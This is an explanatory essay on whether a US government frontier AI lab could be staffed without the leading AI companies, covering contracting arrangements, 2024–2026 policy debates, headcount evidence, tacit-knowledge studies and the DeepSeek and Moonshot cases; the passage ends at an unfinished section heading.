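# Whether a government frontier AI lab could be staffed without the existing AI companies

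## What would it mean to staff a government AI lab without the companies?

A government frontier AI lab would be a public institution that builds frontier models, meaning AI models as capable as any in existence. A few companies now build them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2024, a former OpenAI researcher has predicted that the United States government will take over this work, and a commission that advises Congress has asked for a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. A common objection is that the people who know how to train a frontier model work for these companies (the incumbents), so the government would have to hire an incumbent to run its lab.

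The objection is vaguer than it sounds. A public lab is one that a government owns or funds and whose goals it sets, whoever employs the staff. At Los Alamos, perhaps the best-known American example, nearly everyone works for a contractor. "The people who know how" is vague too, because building a model takes several kinds of expertise, some common and some rare.

### The steps in building a frontier model

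A language model is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the process of setting them.

The work starts with data: web pages, books, computer code, scientific papers and, increasingly, text produced by other models. Data engineers write the software that collects this material, strips out duplicates and junk, and removes test questions that would inflate the model's scores. Researchers work out how much code and mathematics to include, usually by trying candidate mixtures on small models first. Lawyers negotiate licences for the data.

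In pre-training, the model takes in the text as short fragments called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and some capacity for reasoning. Research scientists choose its design and size by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their errors and extrapolating. They get few chances to correct a mistake at full size because each run is long and expensive. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with a trillion parameters, all of them active for every token, and 20 trillion tokens of text would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Fifty thousand chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about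 70 days. If inefficient software halves the useful work per chip, the run takes 140 days and costs about twice as much. The length and cost of a run therefore depend heavily on the engineers who split the calculation across the chips and keep it running when some chips fail.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent that carries out tasks. Staff or hired experts write example answers for it to imitate. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. This work needs reinforcement-learning researchers, engineers to build practice tasks, and many doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write and grade them. Alignment researchers study whether the model does what its developers intend, including in situations that training did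 not cover.

Throughout this work, evaluators test the models. Test designers and statisticians measure what a model can do, while specialists in computer security or biology probe whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The US government already has evaluators at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests companies' models by voluntary agreement. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

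Every step depends on computing infrastructure. Electrical engineers bring in the power, network engineers connect the chips, and programmers write the low-level code that makes each chip run fast. Security staff guard the finished parameters, which a thief could copy like any other file. The government has some experience here too, since the Department of Energy's laboratories have run very large supercomputers for decades.

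Some roles would therefore be harder to fill than others. Electrical engineers and data engineers work all over the economy. The objection is most plausible for full-scale pre-training and reinforcement learning, because people can only practice these on computing clusters that very few employers own.

### Who would sign the pay cheques

An American agency that wants a laboratory can hire the scientists itself as civil servants. The government pays them directly, and federal personnel law governs their hiring, salary and dismissal. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, largely works this way.

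The agency can instead sponsor a federally funded research and development center, or FFRDC, which a contractor runs to meet a long-term government need. The contractor, often a university or a non-profit, employs the staff and pays them with agency money. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, a background paper for Congress, traces the arrangement to the Second World War and to a belief, still common, that the government's rigid rules make it hard to recruit scientists. Because the contractor is the employer, many federal restrictions on pay and hiring do not apply. Twelve agencies sponsored 41 of these centers in February 2026, and the centers carried out more than $31 billion of federally funded research in the 2024 fiscal year, 17% of the total. Each contract runs for up to five years, but agencies can renew it, and the Pacific Northwest National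 Laboratory has operated under the same one since 1964.

Under federal procurement rules, an agency that wants to set up an AI center as an FFRDC must first establish that neither the government nor the private sector can already meet the need as effectively. Several companies sell frontier models to the government, so the agency would have to explain why buying one is not enough. The agency must also have the expertise to review the center's performance, so it would still need to employ some AI specialists of its own. The center must be free of organisational conflicts of interest because it may have access to other suppliers' confidential data. An existing AI company that managed the center while selling rival products would have trouble meeting that condition.

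The third arrangement is called government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO. The state owns the site and equipment, and a contractor, the operator, manages them and employs the staff. GOCO describes who owns and runs a site, while FFRDC is a status under procurement rules, so a place can be both, as Los Alamos is, or only one. The RAND Corporation, a non-profit research institute, runs FFRDCs from its own offices, and private firms operate Army-owned ammunition plants that are not research centers. In a GOCO AI laboratory, the state would probably own the data centre and the model's parameters while the operator employed the researchers.

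Neither contractor arrangement requires the operator to be an AI company. Universities and non-profits have run nuclear laboratories, and a group of organisations can set up a new company to hold a single contract. An agency can also change operators while most of the staff stay.

### Four readings of "without the incumbents"

On the weakest reading, *no operator contract*, the government, a university, or some new body manages the laboratory instead of an incumbent. That manager may hire freely, and may even have an incumbent's engineers on loan. Strictly speaking, this is the only reading that the objection contradicts, since the objection is that a company would have to run the laboratory.

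*No borrowed staff* also excludes people who work in the lab while an existing AI company still pays them, such as secondees, consultants, and engineers a supplier sends with its product. Their employer has an interest in what the lab does and can call them back.

A much stricter rule is *no former employees*, which excludes anyone who learned to build frontier models at an incumbent, even someone who left years ago. It is hard to see why a government would adopt it as policy, since governments routinely hire people trained in industry. The rule is useful mainly as a test of whether the incumbents have a monopoly on the skill. If no team without their former employees can build a frontier model, a public lab would still depend on the incumbents to train its staff, even with no contract between them.

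The strongest reading, *no company models*, bans the incumbents' products as well as their people. The laboratory's programmers could not write code with Claude or ChatGPT, and its researchers could not use those models to produce training data or grade answers. Models with published parameters are a borderline case. The company cannot withdraw a copy that the laboratory has already downloaded, so relying on that copy is a weaker dependence than relying on a subscription.

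Whether a government lab could be staffed without the companies may well depend on what "without" means. A university-run laboratory that recruited fifty people who had resigned from OpenAI would have no operator contract with an incumbent and no borrowed staff, but it would fail a test of *no former employees*. A team of new graduates who write their code with Claude would pass that test but fail one that ruled out company models. Which failure matters depends on why the government wanted independence. If it wants to set the laboratory's research goals, who holds the management contract may matter most. If it fears that a company could cut off or alter a system it relies on, where the staff used to work is irrelevant.

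### Proposals and decisions since 2024

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting that within a few years the US government would start its own project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work. He expected the project to draw in the AI companies' research. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) combined this prediction with ideas from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in a scenario they call the US National Project. They consider it too dangerous to pursue and would prefer an international halt, but one of the questions they list about it is how a central project could bring in other AI developers.

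The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went beyond prediction in its November 2024 annual report. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the first of the report's 32 recommendations was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The plan included multiyear contracts and funding for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies", according to a passage quoted in *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), an online discussion of the report. Both of the proposals that did most to start the debate therefore included the companies, and less has been written about a laboratory without them.

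The attraction of that idea became clearer in early 2026, when the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) fell out with Anthropic. The military was already using Anthropic's model, Claude, on classified systems. Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, but the department insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The quarrel became public in February, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 in September (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In late November,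 Morse thought the full court would probably grant it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The appeals court's reasoning bears on the strongest of the four readings. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude's design to block military uses. That concern is about the product, and some of it would also apply to a public lab that used company models for its daily work. Yet the department responded by going to other suppliers and buying several models. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. Vincent reports that Michael called relying on a single model a mistake.

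Others have concluded that the state should own the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% government stake, which Kimball (2026) attacks in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues for outright public ownership. Either plan would largely avoid the staffing question, since a government that buys a company also gets the employees who choose to stay, while a new public lab has to find its own.

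As of early December 2026, no federal decision has set up such a lab. An executive order in June gave the government a voluntary way to get early access to new models, which left it close to the companies "but not as owner or operator", in the words of The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. The largest public programme, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, had drawn commitments of more than $5 billion by July, according to Stan (2026) in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, but its purpose is to apply AI to scientific research. In the autumn the Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office, after a presidential order told agencies to replace the word "artificial". The renamed office still leads the department's use of AI, as Vincent (2026) describes in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered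 rebrand*, and its flagship platform comes from a contractor, Palantir.

The policy could still change. In October President Trump announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and gave it 120 days, which run into early 2027. One of its chairs, Scott Kupor, also heads the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. Curi writes that the group is weighing how to divide regulation among agencies and how far to rely on the companies to police themselves, but does not mention a government laboratory.

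## Why do some people think only the companies could supply the staff?

Nobody has yet tried to staff an American government frontier lab from scratch, so the objection turns up mainly in blog posts and policy papers, often as a single confident sentence. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Few people can build a frontier model. Headcounts offer a rough check on this, and the number may change if AI takes over part of the research.
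2. Nearly all of those people work for the incumbents. If that is right, public AI labs that hired their own staff should have ended up well short of the frontier.
3. Nobody else could acquire the skill in time. The evidence here is how fast new teams have caught up with the leaders, and how long public agencies took to train specialists in other fields.
4. A public employer could not attract the people who already have the skill. That depends on pay, on security clearances, and on what drew scientists to earlier public laboratories.
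5. So the lab would have to contract an incumbent to run it. This is a solution only if the contract actually brings the people.

Two of these steps are stronger claims than they seem. "A public employer" need not be a federal agency, so the conclusion follows only if the universities, non-profits and purpose-built companies that might run a lab would also fail to attract the right people. That is a much bigger claim than that civil-service salaries are too low. The words "in time" also imply a deadline. A government that wanted a frontier model within 18 months would have to find people who can already build one, while a government with ten years could train them.

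### Why the skill might be scarce

The fullest account of the scarcity is *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, an essay that jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, wrote in 2026 after the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. According to the essay, researchers pick the settings for a large training run partly on instinct and trust that trends from smaller runs will continue. Some experiments work very well for reasons nobody can explain, and when an ordinary run disappoints, the team has to investigate what went wrong. People who have worked on many such runs have tacit knowledge, meaning skill that they learned by doing or by working beside others and would struggle to write down.

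The experts also cannot do one another's jobs. One person understands the network's design, another reinforcement learning, and another the rounding errors that can ruin a long calculation. jhallard writes that talent is "remarkably scarce and non-fungible", and that a handful of particular researchers can make the difference between a leading lab and a middling one.

Hiring those researchers may not be enough either. Meta recruited top people from OpenAI and DeepMind at enormous expense, yet in jhallard's judgement it had still not rejoined the leading American labs by early 2026. jhallard attributes this to the chemistry between researchers, managers and mission. A public lab that assembled a team of stars could have the same problem. But this also weakens the objection, because an existing company that formed a separate team for a government site would have to put a new group together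 too.

Other observations in the essay make a public lab look more feasible. California does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so researchers there can change labs. Many of the most important ones are already rich and care more about the mission and the problems than about another million dollars. OpenAI attracted top researchers as a non-profit, when it could offer them little financial upside. A public lab with a mission that researchers believed in might do the same, although it would now compete with several companies that also offer such a mission.

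The essay considers what would happen if the government forced an existing company to do its bidding, and predicts that key staff would leave. It does not argue that an incumbent should run a government lab. It also predicts that the labs will depend less on key staff as AI automates more of the research, though it leaves open how far that will go.

### Hiring into government: Sitaraman and Pascal against Lockwood

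The most direct exchange about staff took place in the autumn of 2024. That September, Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, and Alex Pascal, who worked on policy at the White House for seven years, published *The National Security Case for Public AI*. They proposed that the US government own and operate data centres, datasets and models alongside the private ones. They want the plan to include frontier models because they think public researchers need them for safety work.

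Sitaraman and Pascal see hiring as the critical element. They argue that agencies have contracted out their technical work for years, which has led to high fees, failures such as the launch of the Affordable Care Act website, and the loss of staff who could tell a good product from a bad one. A contractor built and operated even the Pentagon's shared platform for developing AI, which ran on a private cloud. In-house experts could build public systems and also judge what companies are offering. Sitaraman and Pascal expect such experts to be "more affordable" because people who take these jobs believe in the mission.

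The paper anticipates the objection that government cannot hire or innovate fast enough. It replies that government did both in the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the internet and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. It adds that if public AI would force the government to hire many technical people, that is "a feature, not a bug". This is a good reason to want technical staff in government, but it does not show that the government could hire them. The examples are also weak support for in-house staffing, because Apollo and Warp Speed relied heavily on private contractors. The paper does not estimate how many people a public lab would need or what it would have to pay them.

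A month later Glenn Lockwood, who had worked in government supercomputing before moving to the AI infrastructure business, published an exasperated line-by-line reply, *A critique of the call for public AI*. He calls workforce "the biggest hurdle" and says that people who think more money would clear it have not worked in both government and industry. He thinks affordable, mission-driven AI experts do not exist. Pay matters, he argues, but so do a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and until the government offers all three, more experts will leave it than join. He doubts that training people would help much, because they would realise that they could earn more elsewhere with their new skills.

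Lockwood complains that government agencies are slow because they decide by consensus, and that they find it hard to deal with employees who perform badly. A public data centre full of expensive chips might also stand idle if Congress fails to pass a budget, Lockwood says. Another complaint is that government laboratories lack experience. Lockwood would like to see one train a trillion-parameter model to completion on one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, rather than run a few training steps and write a paper about it.

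Lockwood's favoured examples are the supercomputing programmes of the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation, which contractors run, so the argument is not necessarily a case for handing the lab to OpenAI. One contractor, UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the non-profit Battelle, manages Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Lockwood mentions staying on full salary during a budget lapse because a contractor was the employer. Several of these objections therefore apply much less to a contractor-run laboratory than to a federal agency staffed by civil servants.

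On frontier models, Lockwood goes further and says that competing head-on with the largest companies is "not tractable". Lockwood then advises cooperating with industry and not building a rival lab at all. This is the best-known statement of the objection, but it offers little support for it, since Lockwood accepts most of the premises and then recommends something other than the conclusion.

The two sides differ mainly over whether a mission can make up for lower pay and slower institutions. Neither offers data; Sitaraman and Pascal rely on history, and Lockwood relies on personal experience. Lockwood's experience is more recent and closer to the work, but it comes from laboratories that had not been asked to build a frontier model.

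### Taking the staff over along with the companies

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders propose a way round the recruiting problem. They argue that if investors decide the two companies will never earn enough, the government should take them over, run their research arms like national laboratories and put the staff on civil-service pay. Anyone unhappy with that could go elsewhere, provided that some private lab could still afford to pay more.

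This proposal concedes that the expertise is in the companies. It addresses the pay gap by assuming a crash that also lowers private salaries, so it offers little to a government that wants a lab while the companies are thriving. An agency formed this way would not have a contract with an existing company to run it, but nearly all of its staff would have come from those companies.

Opponents of public ownership have said surprisingly little about skills. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in 2026 that government direction would undermine the private creativity, competition and investment behind America's lead in technology. It made no direct claim about who could staff a public lab, but its argument could be extended to staffing. If expertise comes from many rival teams trying different things, putting the experts under one management might slowly weaken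 it. That would be a concern if the government nationalised the whole industry, but a single public lab would leave the rival teams in place, and its staff could learn from what those teams publish.

### How many people the incumbents employ

The existing AI companies are no longer small. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Fortune (2026). Anthropic reported 5,300 employees when it filed to sell shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). DeepMind's size is harder to establish. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates 4,013 people in March 2026, while Woo (2025), in *Google DeepMind*, put the figure at 5,600 by September 2025. The figures may differ because outsiders draw the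 line between DeepMind and the rest of Google in different places.

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives totals for OpenAI and Anthropic from late 2023. The table compares them with the latest figures. For DeepMind, it uses the lower series, which covers both dates.

| Company | Employees in 2023 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 770 | about 4,500 (March 2026) |
| Anthropic | 300 | about 5,300 (September 2026) |
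| Google DeepMind | 1,917 | about 4,000 (March 2026) |
| Total | about 3,000 | about 13,800 |

Even if nobody has left since 2023, only about 3,000 of the 13,800 people now at the three companies could have been there then, so at least 10,800, or 78%, arrived later. People who moved between the three do not affect this result, because they count in both years' totals. Transfers into DeepMind from elsewhere in Google could account for a small part of the growth.

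These three figures are totals for all staff, including sales, legal and product teams, and none comes with a separate count of technical employees. OpenAI's planned hires cover sales as well as research and engineering. If half the staff did technical work, which is only a guess, the three companies together would have about 7,000 researchers and engineers.

The AI companies have taken on new staff very quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its present staff have been there for less than two years. Many of the jobs must therefore be open to people who have not done them before at an existing AI company. But the newcomers joined teams that already knew how to train a frontier model and had the computers to do it. A new public lab would have to hire experienced people before it could teach newcomers in the same way.

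### What the industry's share of models and graduates means

Figures for the whole field look even more lopsided. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) reports that industry produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, universities 15 and governments two. The United Nations University cites a figure showing that industry's share had passed 90% by 2025. But "industry" includes many companies besides the three incumbents, among them Meta, the French company Mistral and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, and many notable models were never close to the frontier. Industry's share is therefore good evidence that model-building has moved into companies, but not that it has moved into those three in particular.

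In 2011, new PhDs in AI were equally likely to enter academia or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry. The main reason is probably access to computers. Klyman and colleagues report that academics with access to any of the specialised chips used for AI typically had between one and eight. In the same week of 2024, Princeton announced that it would buy 300 of these chips and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. Students could not practise building frontier systems with the few chips universities had, so the ambitious ones had to learn at a company.

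That trend may since have reversed. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual survey of the field, reports that the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and that the new graduates went into academia rather than industry. The summary calls this a notable reversal but does not give the percentage who went into academia, so it cannot replace the 70% figure. If it is right, a public lab could recruit from a growing pool of trained researchers outside the existing AI companies, though few of them would have worked on a full-scale training run.

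An American lab that hoped to avoid hiring from the existing AI companies would find it hard to recruit abroad instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year alone. The United States still has more of them than any other country.

### Those who choose the direction and those who build

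A few people decide what a lab should try next, including which design to scale up, when to abandon an approach and how to divide the computers between experiments. Far more people build and run the systems. Woo's chart of DeepMind lists 24 people who run an organisation of 5,600. Some of the best judges of research are surely not managers, so 24 is not a count of the first group, but it gives an idea of the proportions.

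The scarcity argument is much stronger for the people who choose the research direction than for the engineers who run the computing clusters. An engineer who has managed large clusters for a bank or a national laboratory can learn to manage one for AI, and the software is often familiar. Lockwood points out that much of it is open source, including PyTorch, a toolkit that developers have used for many of the largest training runs. Judgement about which expensive experiment to try next is harder to learn elsewhere, because few places run such experiments.

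These few do change employers, however. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, describes elite researchers moving between rival labs "at dizzying speed". In August 2026 DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, became chairman, and Fortune (2026) reported that Google's longtime chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and several other prominent researchers were leaving on the same day. An existing company can therefore lose the people a government hoped to get by contracting with it. Their leaving does not make them available to a public lab, because the movement Nolan describes is between companies that compete for them with extraordinary pay. A government would have to give them a reason to leave that market.

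### Are there only about 100 of them?

Much of the scarcity argument's force comes from the claim that "maybe 100 people in the world" know how to make a state-of-the-art model. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025, repeats this remark, which its writer, a venture capitalist, had heard earlier from an unnamed technologist. The number is an insider's impression, and nobody appears to have counted. The writer immediately adds that it has since grown, but that people who can push the frontier forward remain very scarce.

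The remark is also ambiguous. If it means people who could personally carry out every step, 100 may be too high, since jhallard describes expertise as split among many specialists. If it means people with enough experience to lead a large training run, 100 might once have been about right. If it means everyone who contributes a necessary skill, 100 is far too low. Even jhallard, who believes strongly in scarcity, speaks of a lab that depends on "200 irreplaceable researchers". That number is only an illustration, but three such labs would have 600.

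Pasricha's early headcounts are firmer evidence. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, the month before it released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Anthropic began 2023 with 85 employees and released its first Claude model in March. Those totals include everyone on the payroll, so a few hundred people at most were enough to build the best model of the time, and fewer than a hundred could build a respectable competitor. Training runs have since become much larger and the work more specialised, so a lab starting today would probably need more people than OpenAI did then.

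Even if very few people have the critical knowledge, that helps the objection less than its supporters suppose. If only 100 people had it and they were spread evenly over three leading companies, each company would be managing with about 33. A public lab might then need to recruit only 30 or so of them, and could hire the rest of its staff from the wider economy. That recruiting campaign would be difficult and expensive, but the government could run it without signing a contract with any of their employers. If the number is in the thousands, the lab has many more candidates and could fill its posts despite more refusals. The number alone is not enough to determine whether the lab needs an existing company, because that depends on whether enough of these people would come and how quickly others could learn what they know.

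## Can a new team learn to build frontier models?

A shortage of experts matters less if other people can learn the job quickly. AI developers publish a great deal they can learn from, including papers, code and finished models. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the skill is tacit. Sociologists of science were studying tacit skill long before large language models existed.

### Lasers and bombs

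For the classic study, *The TEA Set* (1974), Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days.

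Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had a working laser, or had taken on someone who knew how to make one. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved people moving for a long period.

Secrecy was part of the trouble. Rival scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but did not volunteer information. Often, though, the experts themselves did not know what mattered. In an interview with Physics Today, Collins gives the example of a wire that had to be short for the laser to work. Someone who had seen a working laser would build a frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the electrode. Someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. The experts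 could also ask for more precision than the laser needed. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the exact curve its informants had specified, while another successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi looked for the same thing in nuclear weapons design, in a 1995 study that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The designers had simulation programs of up to a million lines of code, but still used their own judgement to decide which results to trust. They thought a recruit with the right physics background needed five years to become useful, and one said full training took ten. Another had tried to write a classified textbook containing everything a designer knew, but could not.

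The history of the Soviet bomb suggests that even a team with a stolen design has a lot to learn. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original, according to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* They also had to produce the plutonium in a country devastated by the war, so missing skill doesn't explain all of the time they took.

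MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge limits to their argument. A country that knows a bomb is possible, and roughly how hard it is to make, is better placed than the first inventors were. Engineers can bring relevant skills from civil nuclear power or conventional weapons, and a crude bomb may take much less skill than a modern one. A newcomer to AI has similar advantages, since it knows which methods worked and can hire people who have run large computing clusters for other purposes.

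### How much of this applies to software

Software removes many of the obstacles that Collins described. A team that downloads another team's training code gets every line of it, including lines whose importance the programmers never noticed. Beginners can practise on a model small enough to train in an afternoon and quickly see whether a change helped, whereas bomb designers had to wait for an occasional and very expensive test.

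The comparison with bombs is closer for full-size training runs. Weapons designers also had excellent software, but they could not be sure that a real explosion would match its predictions. AI researchers have a similar problem when they extrapolate from small models to a run that occupies a large cluster for months. Published weights (a model's parameters) do not solve it. A team that downloads them is like a lab that has one of Collins's lasers but has not been taught to build one. It can run and modify the model, but it cannot tell from the weights which data went into it or how many other designs failed first.

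Written instructions have improved, however. Collins found one unusually complete article about the laser, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but the first group to follow it still began by phoning the authors to check the measurements. Several comparable guides now exist for language models. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its Olmo models with the training data, the code, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. In 2025 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a long account of how its engineers had trained a model with three billion parameters, including the kind of problem that engineers used to hear about from colleagues. A trillion tokens into the run, the team found that the model was doing worse than it should, traced the fault to a mistake in how they had set up random numbers across the chips, and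 started again.

But these guides describe fairly small models, and the companies closest to the frontier disclose less. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. A careful reader could learn to train a decent medium-sized model, but would learn much less about choosing data for a frontier model, running reinforcement learning on a huge scale, or keeping tens of thousands of chips working together. To learn these skills, a new team has to experiment, copy from a finished model, or hire someone who already has them.

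### DeepSeek and Moonshot: learning on the job

DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023 by the head of a hedge fund, is the best test of whether a new team can learn to build frontier models without the existing AI companies. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm, DeepSeek's V3 model matched OpenAI's GPT-4o by December 2024, about 17 months after the company began. DeepSeek had a head start, though, because the hedge fund already had machine-learning staff and thousands of AI chips.

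*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using a database of academic publications that had institutional histories for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever studied or worked at Chinese institutions. The other 90 had some foreign affiliation, including 49 who had been at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. The list of American institutions includes Google once and does not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

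That does not quite prove that DeepSeek had no former employees of the incumbents. The database relies on publications, so it would miss an engineer who spent two years at OpenAI without publishing, and a list of American institutions would not show time at DeepMind in London. The database probably has errors in the other direction too. The list includes Pfizer, a children's hospital in Boston and a cancer centre in Houston, which suggests that some authors' records include the work of other researchers with the same name. If so, the share who never left China is even higher. When Johnston and Zegart updated the study for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, the number of authors had reached 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations had only been at Chinese institutions, almost the same proportion as before.

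DeepSeek's founder has said that he hired mainly recent graduates and people a few years into their careers. Zegart and Johnston dispute the popular image of the team as beginners, because many of its researchers had solid publication records. The researchers had a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for the people behind OpenAI's o1 model, though these figures could be too high if some researchers were mistaken for other people. Both descriptions can be true, since a recent graduate can have several well-known papers but no experience of a frontier training run.

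The team was also small. V3's technical report credits 197 people, about 150 of whom worked in research and engineering, while most of the others annotated data. Training the model took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual rule of thumb. A run with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need 36 times as much computation. DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million covers only the final run, and Zegart and Johnston cite expert estimates closer to $500 million for computing as a whole. A government should probably budget from the larger figure, because a team without experienced staff has to learn by running experiments, which also use chips.

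Moonshot, another Chinese company, is a less clear case because its founder, Yang Zhilin, had worked at an incumbent. After starting out in research, he took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked at Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind, though no one there had yet built a model like today's. Moonshot recruited heavily from Chinese universities and had about 300 employees at the start of 2026. In July 2025, 28 months after its founding, it released Kimi K2, then one of the best models with public weights. Moonshot has not published its total computing budget, but K2's 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens suggest that pre-training took about as much computing as V3's.

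Moonshot has since come closer to the frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November 2026.

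### How much did they copy?

Both companies may have had help from the incumbents' models, if not from their people. In distillation, developers train a model on a stronger model's outputs. For example, they might collect a million worked answers from Claude and train their own model to imitate them. This can replace some of the expert labour in post-training, and it lets a weaker team benefit from a stronger team's choices without understanding them.

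OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, or training on their outputs. DeepSeek replied that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, though the web pages it had collected contained some. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 3.4 million of these to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. In September three US security agencies made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek. Few people now doubt that distillation happens, but they disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers catch up. Reuters reported in November that one US official called it the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one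 factor among several.

Test results give some support to the official's view. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, combines results from many kinds of task in its Intelligence Index. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index in October, basing 60% of it on tests with private questions or answers, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points behind the leader to 12. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. A model that had learned by imitation might well do better on familiar problems than on new ones, but so might a model whose developers had concentrated on the public tests. The new index also contains harder tasks, which might explain some of Kimi's drop.

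Distillation cannot be the whole explanation, because a team has to be able to train a very large model before it has anything to distil into. Engineers do not learn from Claude's answers how to split a calculation across thousands of chips or recover when some fail. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved copy while training V3. R1 is also hard to explain as an imitation of o1, because OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it worked examples.

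The Chinese cases are therefore evidence that people can learn to do this work without being trained by the existing companies, but much weaker evidence that a lab could manage without those companies' products. An American public lab could not openly copy Moonshot's alleged methods, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. It would have to negotiate a licence or learn from models with public weights.

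### xAI and Meta: hiring people who already knew

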